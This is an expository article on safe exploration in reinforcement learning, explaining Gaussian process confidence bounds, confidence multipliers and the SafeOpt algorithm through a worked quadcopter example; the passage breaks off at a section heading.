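# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with probabilistic models that predict constraint violations

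## Safe exploration and why it needs predictions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by acting and observing the consequences. It has to try actions whose outcomes it does not know, and on a real machine some of those trials can break the machine or injure someone. Safe exploration means meeting a safety constraint in every trial during learning. One family of methods fits a probabilistic model to past trials and uses it to predict, before each new trial, whether the constraint will hold.

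A small quadcopter must learn to hover over a marked spot in a room. Its state at each instant is its position, tilt and velocity, and its action is the thrust of its four rotors. A policy is a rule that turns states into actions. Here it might contain just two adjustable numbers, one for how hard the quadcopter corrects an error in position and one for how strongly it damps its own motion. After every action the quadcopter receives a reward, a number that is high when it is close to the spot. One flight is an episode, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward per episode. A candidate policy is a setting of the two numbers that the quadcopter has not yet tried. If safety means keeping at least half a meter from the walls, the safety score is the smallest distance from the walls recorded during a flight, and the safety threshold, written h, is half a meter.

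Ordinary learning algorithms ignore h while they explore. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that common exploration rules either choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, so they have no mechanism for avoiding danger. The worst result in a video game is a lost score, but a helicopter exploring this way can crash.

A good simulator removes much of the difficulty, because simulated crashes do no harm. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, accept that safe exploration is unnecessary where a high-fidelity simulator or a massive dataset exists. They add that perfect simulators are rare for robots and cars, and that a policy trained in simulation still faces uncertainty when it continues learning in the real world.

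### Three demands that go by the name of safety

The weakest safety requirement is that the final policy be safe. A quadcopter that crashes two hundred times during training and then flies without crashing meets this requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by when their safety guarantees apply, and many of the guarantees it lists apply only after learning has converged.

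A stricter requirement is that violations be few on average. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier algorithms whose total violation over K episodes grows in proportion to √K. The average per episode shrinks toward zero, but the total keeps growing and is ten times as large after 10,000 episodes as after 100.

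Safe exploration requires that no trial violate the constraint. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, defines it as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) call this substantially harder than achieving safety after convergence or in expectation, and argue that neither of those is enough when a single violation can do damage.

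Guarantees of no violation usually hold only with some probability, because a model fitted to noisy measurements can be wrong. They allow a failure probability δ for the whole run. With δ = 0.05, a run has at most a 5% chance of containing any violation, provided the guarantee's assumptions are true. Some applications can also tolerate a few failures. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) defines the problem with an explicit limit on the number of failures. This limit may be fairly large when a failure is only the crash of an expensive simulation, but it is zero in much of the work the paper surveys.

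### The circle and the two assumptions that break it

A learner that must never violate a constraint has to know that a policy is safe before trying it, but it learns whether the policy is safe by trying it. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a "notorious paradox".

Without assumptions about the unknown function that links settings to safety scores, a learner cannot guarantee that an untried setting is safe. Suppose the quadcopter has flown fifty settings of its two numbers, all of them safely. For any untried setting, one can draw a function that fits all fifty measurements but falls below h at that setting. The same argument works after fifty thousand flights. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless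 task", and Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, say much the same about learning how a system moves.

Nearly all methods therefore assume a safe starting point. Without one, as Murali and colleagues note, the learner could not certify anything as safe at the outset, and its first action would be unconstrained. The starting policy can perform poorly as long as it is safe. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots that tune their own controller parameters with zero failures allowed, takes its starting policy from a simulation or from expert knowledge. Liu and colleagues show that the safety guarantee depends on what is known beforehand. If they know a policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin, their algorithm stays within the constraint in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. If they know only that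 such a policy exists and how large its margin is, they can guarantee only that the total violation stays bounded however long learning lasts. Their measure of the total lets episodes that stay below the limit offset episodes that exceed it.

The other assumption is that similar policies have similar results. It usually takes the form of a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the safety score can change as the settings change. Suppose a flight with damping 2.0 kept 0.9 meters from the walls, and changing the damping by one unit can change this distance by at most 2 meters. Then every damping value within 0.2 of the tested one keeps at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5 meters, which is exactly h. The learner may therefore fly at 2.2, which it hasn't tested. If that flight keeps 1.1 meters, values up to 2.5 are safe by the same calculation. In this way, the safe set, meaning the policies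 that the model currently certifies as safe, grows outward from the starting point. If L were 4, the first step could be only half as long, so a more cautious (larger) L slows the learner down.

Real measurements contain noise, and this arithmetic uses only the worst case. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, allows the same kind of inference from noisy data and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

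Yang and colleagues argue that even a cleverer method could not do without continuity. The learner collects data only at combinations of state and action that the current model certifies as safe. To add another combination to this region, the model must first rule out some bad outcome at a combination outside that region. Measurements from inside must therefore carry information about the outside, which is possible only if the system has some form of continuity. The argument also implies that exploration can stop when the model can rule out nothing further, and the region certified by then may be smaller than the region that is truly safe.

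Berkenkamp and colleagues note that some physical systems are discontinuous, so a slight change in the policy can lead to drastically different behavior.

### Learning scores or learning dynamics

A model can learn the score of each policy and nothing else. For the quadcopter, it would take the two controller numbers as input and predict the flight's safety score, without modelling how air, rotors and walls produce it. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, works this way. In each trial, the learner chooses settings x and observes the score f(x) plus noise. One trial does not change the conditions of the next, so the learner can jump to any settings it has certified as safe. Sui and colleagues chose this narrower problem to get simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. However, the system has to return to its starting condition before each trial, and the resulting policy suits only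 one task, as Berkenkamp and colleagues observe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that such methods can handle only a few parameters.

Alternatively, the model can learn the dynamics, the function that gives the next state from the current state and action. Once the dynamics are known well enough, one can simulate any policy step by step, even one quite unlike those already tried. Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a known part, such as textbook physics, and an unknown error that they estimate from data. They use the resulting model to certify that the system will always return to its target state.

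The learner now has to travel to the places where it wants to measure, and it may reach a safe place that it can't safely leave. Murali and colleagues consider a Mars rover that knows how its moves change its position but not which terrain is safe. Their algorithm certifies a location only if the rover can get there and back by safe paths.

### A budget on total cost and a limit at every moment

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A CMDP adds a cost c for every state and action, and a budget d. The task is to find the policy π that solves

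maximize E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, the sums run over an episode, and E is the average over the random episodes that π produces. Many versions give later steps less weight. A limit that holds at every moment is a different condition: the safety score g(sₜ) must be at least h at every single step t.

For example, suppose the cost is 1 for each time step that the quadcopter spends too close to a wall, and the budget is d = 1. A policy that flies perfectly in 99 flights out of 100 and scrapes along a wall for 50 steps in the remaining one has an expected cost of 0.5. That is only half the budget, but the policy still damages the quadcopter about once in every 100 flights.

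A smaller budget helps, but it can also rule out policies that are already safe enough. The chance of ever coming too close cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent there, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two kinds of constraint. A budget of d = 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of a violation at or below 1%. The policy just described has a chance of exactly 1%, but the learner would reject it because its rare failures last so long that its expected cost is 50 times the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) therefore directly constrain the probability of staying safe for a whole episode. They trained their policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

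The right form of constraint depends on the harm. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends a budget over the episode for quantities such as energy use, and a limit at every step for avoiding accidents and damage. Wachi and colleagues note that the per-step limit, which is stricter, tends to reduce reward.

The form of a constraint is separate from when it must hold. Wendl and colleagues use a budget and require every policy tried during learning to respect it, though they tolerate mediocre reward during that time. This counts as safe exploration, but the budget constrains only an average, so a single flight can still go badly.

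A budget on expected cost also makes exploration easier, because a learner can follow a known safe policy and, with a small probability, try an unknown action. Costs have an upper limit, so the expected cost rises only slightly whatever that action does. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues can therefore start from one safe policy and explore without assuming that similar actions have similar effects. It needs slack in the budget, and their bound on the reward lost during learning grows as the slack shrinks. A limit that applies at every moment doesn't allow this kind of exploration, because one bad action violates it.

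### Where the idea came from

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues set out the problem for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They used a simplified simulation of a gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but can set off a damaging "humming" in the combustion chamber. Any reward below −1 counted as fatal. The learner has to predict, not just check the present state, because many states look safe when a fatal reward is already unavoidable. For example, at a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, their equations give a reward of about 3.2, but the reward falls below −1 at the sixth step even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step.

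Hans and colleagues proposed two components that recur throughout the later literature. One is a safety function, learned from earlier data, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow an action. The other is a backup policy, already known to be safe, which takes over when the learner reaches unfamiliar states. In both simulated experiments, the learner explored large parts of the state space without a fatal step. It explored less when the backup policy came from a short demonstration than when it was ready-made, because the weaker backup forced the learner to turn around earlier.

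Their safety estimates did not include a measure of uncertainty, however. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that a best estimate alone cannot guarantee safety. They defined a safe policy as one from which the learner can return home with a chosen probability. In one of their examples, a learner considers two maps equally likely, and each map has a different route home. The learner can be certain that a return route exists and still be unsafe, because it does not know which route to take. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and tested it on grid worlds and Martian terrain.

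Two papers brought Gaussian processes to safe exploration in 2015. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) wanted to measure combustion engines and gas turbines without entering critical regions. They trained a Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe, and derived an upper bound on the probability of failure. Sui and colleagues (2015) published SafeOpt, which they intended for medical treatment among other uses. A physician may choose among many therapies, some of them new, and should begin with those most similar to therapies already known to be safe.

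Amodei and colleagues then included safe exploration in their 2016 list of concrete AI safety problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. They granted that engineers often manage with hard-coded rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. But they thought nobody could list beforehand every possible failure for a learner that runs a power grid.

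## How a probabilistic model predicts a constraint violation

To judge an untried setting x of the quadcopter's controller, the learner needs an estimate of its safety score f(x) and a measure of how wrong that estimate could be. A Gaussian process (GP) provides both. Each measurement narrows its distribution over the functions that f might be. At every x the distribution has a mean μ(x), which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation σ(x). The learner subtracts β standard deviations from the mean, where β is the confidence multiplier, and certifies x as safe if

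μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

Computing μ and σ is routine. Choosing β is harder, and the safety guarantee depends on it.

### From measurements to a prediction

A GP treats the scores at any finite set of inputs as jointly normally distributed. The covariance between the scores at two inputs comes from a kernel k(x, x′), which expresses the assumption that similar policies have similar results. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel with variance 1,

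k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have almost equal scores, and inputs several length scales apart have almost unrelated ones. Functions drawn from this GP are very smooth. The main alternative, the Matérn kernel, has a second parameter that allows rougher functions.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, the paper from which SafeOpt takes its multiplier, give the standard formulas for the prediction after t measurements:

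μ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ is the list of measured scores, kₜ(x) lists the covariances between x and each measured input, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the measured inputs, λ is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured scores. The variance is its value before any data minus the reduction due to the measurements.

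Let x be a single controller setting, counted from the one that the quadcopter has already flown, and count scores from the threshold, so that h = 0. The length scale is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the one flight so far gave a score of 1.5 at x = 0. With one measurement the formulas reduce to μ(x) = 1.5 k(x, 0)/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.01. At x = 0.5 the covariance k(x, 0) is 0.88, so the mean is 1.31 and the standard deviation 0.48. The same calculation at four inputs gives these values:

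| x | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 3 | Chance that f(x) < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.19 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.69 | −0.30 | −1.00 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | −2.98 | 49% |

At x = 0.5, the learner certifies the setting as safe with β = 2 but rejects it with β = 3, using the same data. At x = 0.8, the predicted mean score is well above the threshold, but the chance of a violation is about 6%, which a learner using only the mean would miss. By x = 3, the measurement has almost no influence, and the prediction returns to what it was before any flight. The safe set therefore ends at some distance from the data, about 0.66 with β = 2 and 0.46 with β = 3.

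More data moves this limit outward. If the learner flies with x = 0.5 and measures 1.3, the standard deviation at x = 0.8 falls from 0.69 to 0.21. With β = 2, the lower bound at x = 0.8 then rises from −0.30 to 0.64.

The length scale affects the lower bound as much as the data does. With only the first measurement, the lower bound at x = 0.5 is 0.65 for ℓ = 2, even with β = 3, but −0.69 for ℓ = 0.5 with β = 2. The formula for σ includes the measured inputs but not the measured scores, so scores that appear to vary too quickly for the chosen length scale don't widen the band unless someone changes the kernel.

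### Why a small chance at each point is not enough

A learner could accept any setting whose chance of violation is at most 1%. If it ran 50 trials at exactly 1%, and the errors were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one violation. The learner also picks its trials using the same noisy data that produced the predictions. When noise makes a measured score too high, the neighboring settings look safer than they are, and the learner is likely to try them next.

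The guarantee must therefore cover all inputs and all rounds at once:

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for every x and every t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A model with this property is well calibrated. As long as the true constraint function lies inside the band everywhere, every setting certified as safe is safe, regardless of the order in which the learner tries them. The chance of any violation in the entire run is therefore at most δ.

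The simplest way to get such a band is to divide δ among all the ways in which it could fail. For one input in one round, Srinivas and colleagues show that the score leaves the band with probability at most exp(−β²/2). They give each of the |D| candidate inputs an equal share of δ and give round t the fraction 6/(π²t²), because these fractions add up to 1. The result is

βₜ = √(2 ln(|D|π²t² / (6δ))).

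For 1,000 settings and δ = 0.01, this is 4.9 in the first round, 5.8 in the tenth and 6.5 in the hundredth. If the inputs are continuous, there are infinitely many, so the proof places a grid over them and uses smoothness to cover the inputs between grid points. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) uses the same two techniques for other kinds of noise.

This calculation treats f as a random function drawn from the GP, but the quadcopter has one particular f, which is unknown and fixed. A 99% guarantee averaged over random functions can hold even if failure is certain on a particular function, provided that such functions are rare under the GP. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that SafeOpt needs a guarantee for a fixed f, where the only randomness comes from the data. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017),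 in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, treat f as fixed and use the GP only to compute μ and σ. The noise need not be normal, but they require it to be sub-Gaussian with scale R, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

If f is not random, the proof instead relies on a limit on f's complexity, so that f cannot vary arbitrarily between the measurements.

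### The RKHS norm

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel contains the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centered at different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. For a function f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the RKHS norm is

‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

A bump of height 1 with the same shape and width as the squared exponential kernel has norm 1, and a bump twice as high has norm 2. Narrowing the first bump to three quarters of its width, without changing its height, raises the norm to about 1.26. At half the width the norm is infinite, so the function isn't in the space. The norm therefore depends on both f and the kernel, and a bound that is right for one length scale may be wrong for another.

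The guarantees require a known number B that is at least as large as ‖f‖. With kernel variance 1, such a bound means that f never goes above B or below −B. It also limits how much f can change between two inputs, as Chowdhury and Gopalan point out, and for the squared exponential kernel their inequality becomes

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(2 − 2k(x, x′)) ≤ (B/ℓ) |x − x′|.

So B/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz constant.

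Functions drawn from the GP don't satisfy this assumption. Srinivas and colleagues note that such functions have infinite norm with probability one, because they are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. Neither assumption implies the other, so a guarantee proved under one doesn't carry over to the other.

B cannot be measured directly. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) call a tight upper bound "notoriously difficult" to obtain in practice. Newer methods still need B. For example, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which speeds up GP predictions for controllers that plan ahead, takes it as an input.

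### Information gain

The other quantity in the multipliers describes how much there is to learn. Measurements at inputs x₁, …, xₜ have an information gain of

½ ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) = ½ Σₛ ln(1 + σ²ₛ₋₁(xₛ)/λ),

where det is the determinant and σₛ₋₁(xₛ) is the standard deviation at the s-th input just before the learner measures there. A measurement adds much where the prediction was uncertain and little where it was already precise. In the example, the first flight contributes 2.31. A second flight at the same setting would add 0.34, and one at x = 0.5 would add 1.59.

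The maximum information gain γₜ is the largest information gain possible from t inputs. It depends on the kernel and the range of inputs, but not on f. Srinivas and colleagues bound its growth for several kernels. For the squared exponential kernel it grows at most like (ln t)^(d+1), where d is the number of policy parameters. For Matérn kernels it can grow like a power of t, because measurements of a rougher function leave more of it uncertain. Finding the best t inputs exactly is NP-hard, but always measuring where σ is largest achieves at least 63% of the maximum gain. Dividing the gain from those measurements by 0.63 therefore gives an upper bound on γₜ. One can compute this bound before the first trial, since σ does not depend on the scores.

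### Three confidence multipliers

SafeOpt uses the multiplier that Srinivas and colleagues derived for a fixed f. Sui and colleagues write β for its square and B for a bound on the squared norm. With β as the multiplier itself and B as a bound on the norm, it is

β = √(2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)).

Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced this with

β = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The third version does not need γ. It uses the determinant from the learner's own measurements:

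β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues trace this bound to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis and say that machine learning researchers have rarely used it. The learner can compute it after every trial.

The sizes differ greatly, for example when γ = 3, t = 10, δ = 0.01, λ = 1, the norm bound is 1 and the noise scale is 1.

| Multiplier | Noise it allows | What the user must supply | Value |
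|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | bounded | B, noise limit, γ | 545 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | sub-Gaussian | B, R, γ | 5.1 |
| Determinant form | sub-Gaussian | B, R | at most 4.9 |

The last value is a maximum because the information gained from the actual measurements cannot exceed γ. If the learner measures in a small region, as a safe learner does at first, the determinant and β are both smaller. The determinant form also works for any positive λ, whereas Fiedler, Menn and colleagues state that Chowdhury and Gopalan's version needs a GP noise variance of at least 1.

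A multiplier of 545 is too large to be useful in practice. In the one-flight example, it would give a lower bound of about −53 at x = 0, the setting that has already flown safely. Any multiplier above 15 fails to certify even that setting. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) observe in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that such overly cautious bounds often led practitioners to replace the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee.

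The values 2 and 3 in the example were also rules of thumb. Suppose the norm bound is B = 2 and the noise scale is R = 0.1. The determinant after one measurement is then 101, so with δ = 0.01 the formula gives a proven multiplier of β = 2 + √(4.6 + 9.2) = 5.7. With this multiplier, the learner can certify settings only up to x = 0.24 instead of 0.66, so it could not yet run the trial at x = 0.5.

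The same multipliers also work for learned dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) fits one GP to each component of the next state and extends Chowdhury and Gopalan's result to all components together. The resulting band covers every state-action pair in every episode. For dₓ components, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(dₓ/δ), so the number of components enters only through a logarithm.

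### Where the multiplier comes from

The determinant form has two terms because the error μ(x) − f(x) has two sources. The first is that the GP pulls its estimates toward zero, more strongly where data are scarce. Even at x = 0, where the measurement was 1.5, it predicts 1.49. For any f with norm at most B, this pull causes an error of at most Bσ(x), which accounts for the first term.

The second source is measurement noise, which also affects the mean at inputs other than the one measured. The proof combines the noise εₛ from each measurement s into a single function, Σ εₛ k(·, xₛ), and measures its size N relative to the amount of data collected. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise shifts the mean at x by at most Nσ(x)/√λ. Because N doesn't depend on x, a bound on N limits the shift at all inputs simultaneously, so the proof doesn't need a grid or have to divide δ among inputs.

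It remains to limit N in every round. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a short proof based on the quantity

Mₜ = exp(Nₜ²/(2R²)) / √det(I + Kₜ/λ).

It starts at 1, and whatever input the learner picks next, its expected value in the next round is no higher than its current value. A gambler's wealth behaves in the same way in a casino where no bet is favorable. According to Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.01, at most one gambler in a hundred will ever multiply the initial stake by a hundred, however long they all play. So with probability at least 1 − δ, Mₜ stays below 1/δ in every round, and solving this for Nₜ gives

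Nₜ ≤ R √(ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Dividing by √λ produces the second term of the multiplier.

Srinivas and colleagues also use the Cauchy–Schwarz step, but they then bound the noise in each round with a general inequality and add up the failure probabilities over all rounds. The factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm come from this cruder method. Chowdhury and Gopalan avoid it with a more complicated proof. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the inequality behind that proof is nearly the same as their own when λ = 1.

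When all the inputs are fixed in advance, without looking at the scores, a multiplier β that grows only logarithmically with the number of measurements is enough for many kernels. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that a learner that chooses inputs as it goes cannot always use such a small multiplier. They constructed a kernel and a rule for choosing inputs under which the error at a point named beforehand reaches the order of √γ standard deviations with probability at least 6/11. A better proof therefore cannot remove β's growth with √γ for every kernel and every learner. The kernel they constructed is a special case, and the question remains open for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels that safe exploration mostly uses.

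The margin βσ shrinks even as β grows, as long as σ falls faster. If the quadcopter repeats the flight at x = 0 a hundred times, the proven multiplier β rises from 5.7 to 6.3, but the standard deviation σ there falls from 0.10 to 0.01, so the margin shrinks from 0.57 to 0.06.

Tokmak and colleagues avoid B. They draw many random functions consistent with the measurements and use the highest and lowest values at each input as the band. A theorem about random samples determines how many functions they need. They used this method to tune the controller of a real pendulum on a rotating arm without a safety violation. But the theorem assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so the guarantee again applies to random functions rather than a fixed function.

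### Extending a certificate with a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant L offers another way to certify settings that the learner has not tried. From a setting x that is already in the safe set, Sui and colleagues certify every x′ for which

μ(x) − βσ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two settings. This is the calculation from the noise-free case, with the lower bound in place of the exact score.

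In the example with β = 5.7, the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.92. The norm bound B = 2 implies L = 2, so the Lipschitz rule certifies settings up to 0.92/2 = 0.46. This is almost twice as far as the band alone allows (0.24), although both limits follow from the same assumption about f. If the engineer knew only that L was at most 4, the rule would reach 0.23 and add nothing. The comparison can change as data accumulate, because the GP combines all the measurements while the Lipschitz rule uses one setting at a time.

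The basic form of SafeOpt relies on the Lipschitz rule. Sui and colleagues also allow a version that certifies a setting if it passes either the Lipschitz rule or the test on the GP's lower bound. This version expands the safe set more aggressively and depends less on the choice of L, but their bound on the number of trials becomes worse. They note that in practice one can drop the Lipschitz rule and use the GP's lower bound alone. Safety then depends on β, which in turn depends on B. Keeping the rule requires a value for L, which Tokmak and colleagues observe is easier to interpret than B but usually also unknown.

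### Uncertainty about the function and noise in the trials

The standard deviation σ(x) measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. After a hundred flights at x = 0 it is 0.01, and more flights would reduce it further. The recorded scores also contain noise, which scatters them around f(0) with a standard deviation of 0.1 however often the quadcopter flies. A forecast of the next recorded score has to include both the epistemic uncertainty and the noise, so its standard deviation is √(σ² + λ), which falls from 0.14 after one flight to 0.10 after a hundred and then stays there.

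The certificate applies to f(x), not to the score of an individual flight. If the noise is an error in the position sensor, f(x) is the true distance from the wall, so it is the right quantity to certify. But if gusts of wind cause the scatter, the true distance varies from flight to flight. A policy with f(x) exactly at the threshold would then come too close to the wall in about half of its flights, even though its certificate is correct, so the engineer has to raise the threshold. If the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, requiring f(x) ≥ h + 0.3 keeps the share of flights that come too close to about 0.1%.

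Methods that learn the dynamics also separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. Vignola and colleagues treat the next state as the output of an unknown function plus random noise. Their calibrated band covers only the function. They average over the noise because their constraint limits expected cost. To explore, they require each policy to visit states and actions where epistemic uncertainty is still large, and they estimate that uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks when a GP would be too slow. A learner that explored wherever total scatter was largest would keep returning to the gustiest conditions, where the scores vary most but it may have little left to learn.

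## How SafeOpt chooses what to try

A confidence band lets a learner work out which settings it is allowed to try, but not which one to try next. Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt to determine both in every round.

SafeOpt searches a finite set of candidates for the one with the highest value of an unknown function f. Its trials are noisy, and every candidate it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold, so f is both the reward and the safety score. In one of the original tests, f is a viewer's rating of a film. The learner looks for films that the viewer loves and must never propose one that the viewer rates below h. On a robot, reward and safety can conflict, since a controller with strong corrections can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore gives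 safety its own functions. The single-function version is enough to explain how SafeOpt chooses what to try.

The user supplies the GP's kernel and noise level, the threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L, and a seed set S₀ of candidates known to be safe.

### One round

SafeOpt starts each round by computing the GP's interval, μ(x) ± βσ(x), at every candidate x and intersecting it with the interval kept from earlier rounds. The overlap runs from low(x) to high(x), and its width is high(x) − low(x).

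Intersecting does not make the intervals less reliable, because if the true score lies in every interval of the run, it also lies in their overlap. An empty overlap would prove that at least one interval was wrong. Intersecting also ensures that low(x) never falls and high(x) never rises. The GP's own intervals don't ensure this, because β grows and a poor result nearby can pull the mean down. Before the first trial, each seed has the interval from h to infinity, and every other candidate has the whole number line. The seeds therefore stay certified whatever the GP predicts later. Even with a multiplier as large as 545, SafeOpt would still have a candidate to try, though for a long time it would only repeat the seed.

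Next, SafeOpt applies the Lipschitz rule, now with low(x) as the lower bound. A candidate x′ enters the safe set S if some x already in S satisfies

low(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Since low(x) never falls, S never shrinks.

Within S, the algorithm looks for two kinds of useful candidates. The expanders, G, are those whose trial might enlarge S. A candidate x in S is an expander if at least one x′ outside S satisfies

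high(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This test is the safety rule with the upper end of the interval in place of the lower end. It checks whether SafeOpt could certify x′ if the score at x turned out as high as the interval allows. SafeOpt uses the upper end only to decide which safe candidate is worth measuring, and it still uses the lower end to decide whether a candidate is safe.

The possible maximizers, M, are the candidates in S that might have the highest score in S. A candidate x in S belongs to M if high(x) is at least as large as the largest low value in S. Otherwise, it is certainly worse than another candidate that SafeOpt has already certified.

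SafeOpt then tries the candidate with the widest interval in G or M, and updates the GP with the result. It ignores safe candidates that are in neither set, however uncertain their scores. Schreiter and colleagues' engine-testing method instead tries the most uncertain point in the whole safe region. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig consider this wasteful when the aim is to find a maximum, because the learner maps the entire function.

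SafeOpt has no parameter that sets the balance between enlarging the safe set S and finding the best candidate in it. Early in a run, the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of S, so SafeOpt mostly expands the set. Once scores near the edge come close to the threshold, it alternates between expanding S and looking for the best candidate.

### A round by hand

Suppose the candidates are the settings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with h = 0 and L = 1, so neighboring settings differ in score by at most 1. Setting 0 is the seed, and after some trials its interval is [1.2, 1.8]. Because 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 is above the threshold, SafeOpt certifies setting 1. Setting 2 is two steps from the seed, and 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so it stays outside S.

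The interval at setting 1 is [0.9, 2.5]. Setting 1 is an expander, because a score of 2.5 there would certify settings 2 (2.5 − 1 = 1.5) and 3 (2.5 − 2 = 0.5). Setting 0 is not, because even a score of 1.8 there would not certify setting 2. Both settings are possible maximizers, and SafeOpt tries setting 1 because its interval is wider.

The result shrinks the interval at setting 1 to [1.6, 2.0]. This certifies setting 2, because 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, but not setting 3, because 1.6 − 2 = −0.4. Suppose the GP now gives setting 2 the interval [0.7, 1.5] and, for simplicity, leaves setting 0 unchanged.

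| Round | Setting | Interval | Width | Expander | Possible maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | [1.2, 1.8] | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | [0.9, 2.5] | 1.6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | [1.2, 1.8] | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 2 | 1 | [1.6, 2.0] | 0.4 | yes, barely | yes |
| 2 | 2 | [0.7, 1.5] | 0.8 | yes | no |

In the second round, SafeOpt tries setting 2 because a score of 1 or more there would certify setting 3 as safe. Setting 2 itself cannot be the best, since its score is at most 1.5 and setting 1 scores at least 1.6.

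Suppose settings 0 to 4 have true scores of 1.5, 1.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. After enough trials at setting 2, the lower end of setting 2's interval passes 1.0 and setting 3 enters S. Trials at setting 3 then certify setting 4, which has the highest score. The learner reaches setting 4 by trying a setting that scores lower than one already in S.

### Two simpler rules

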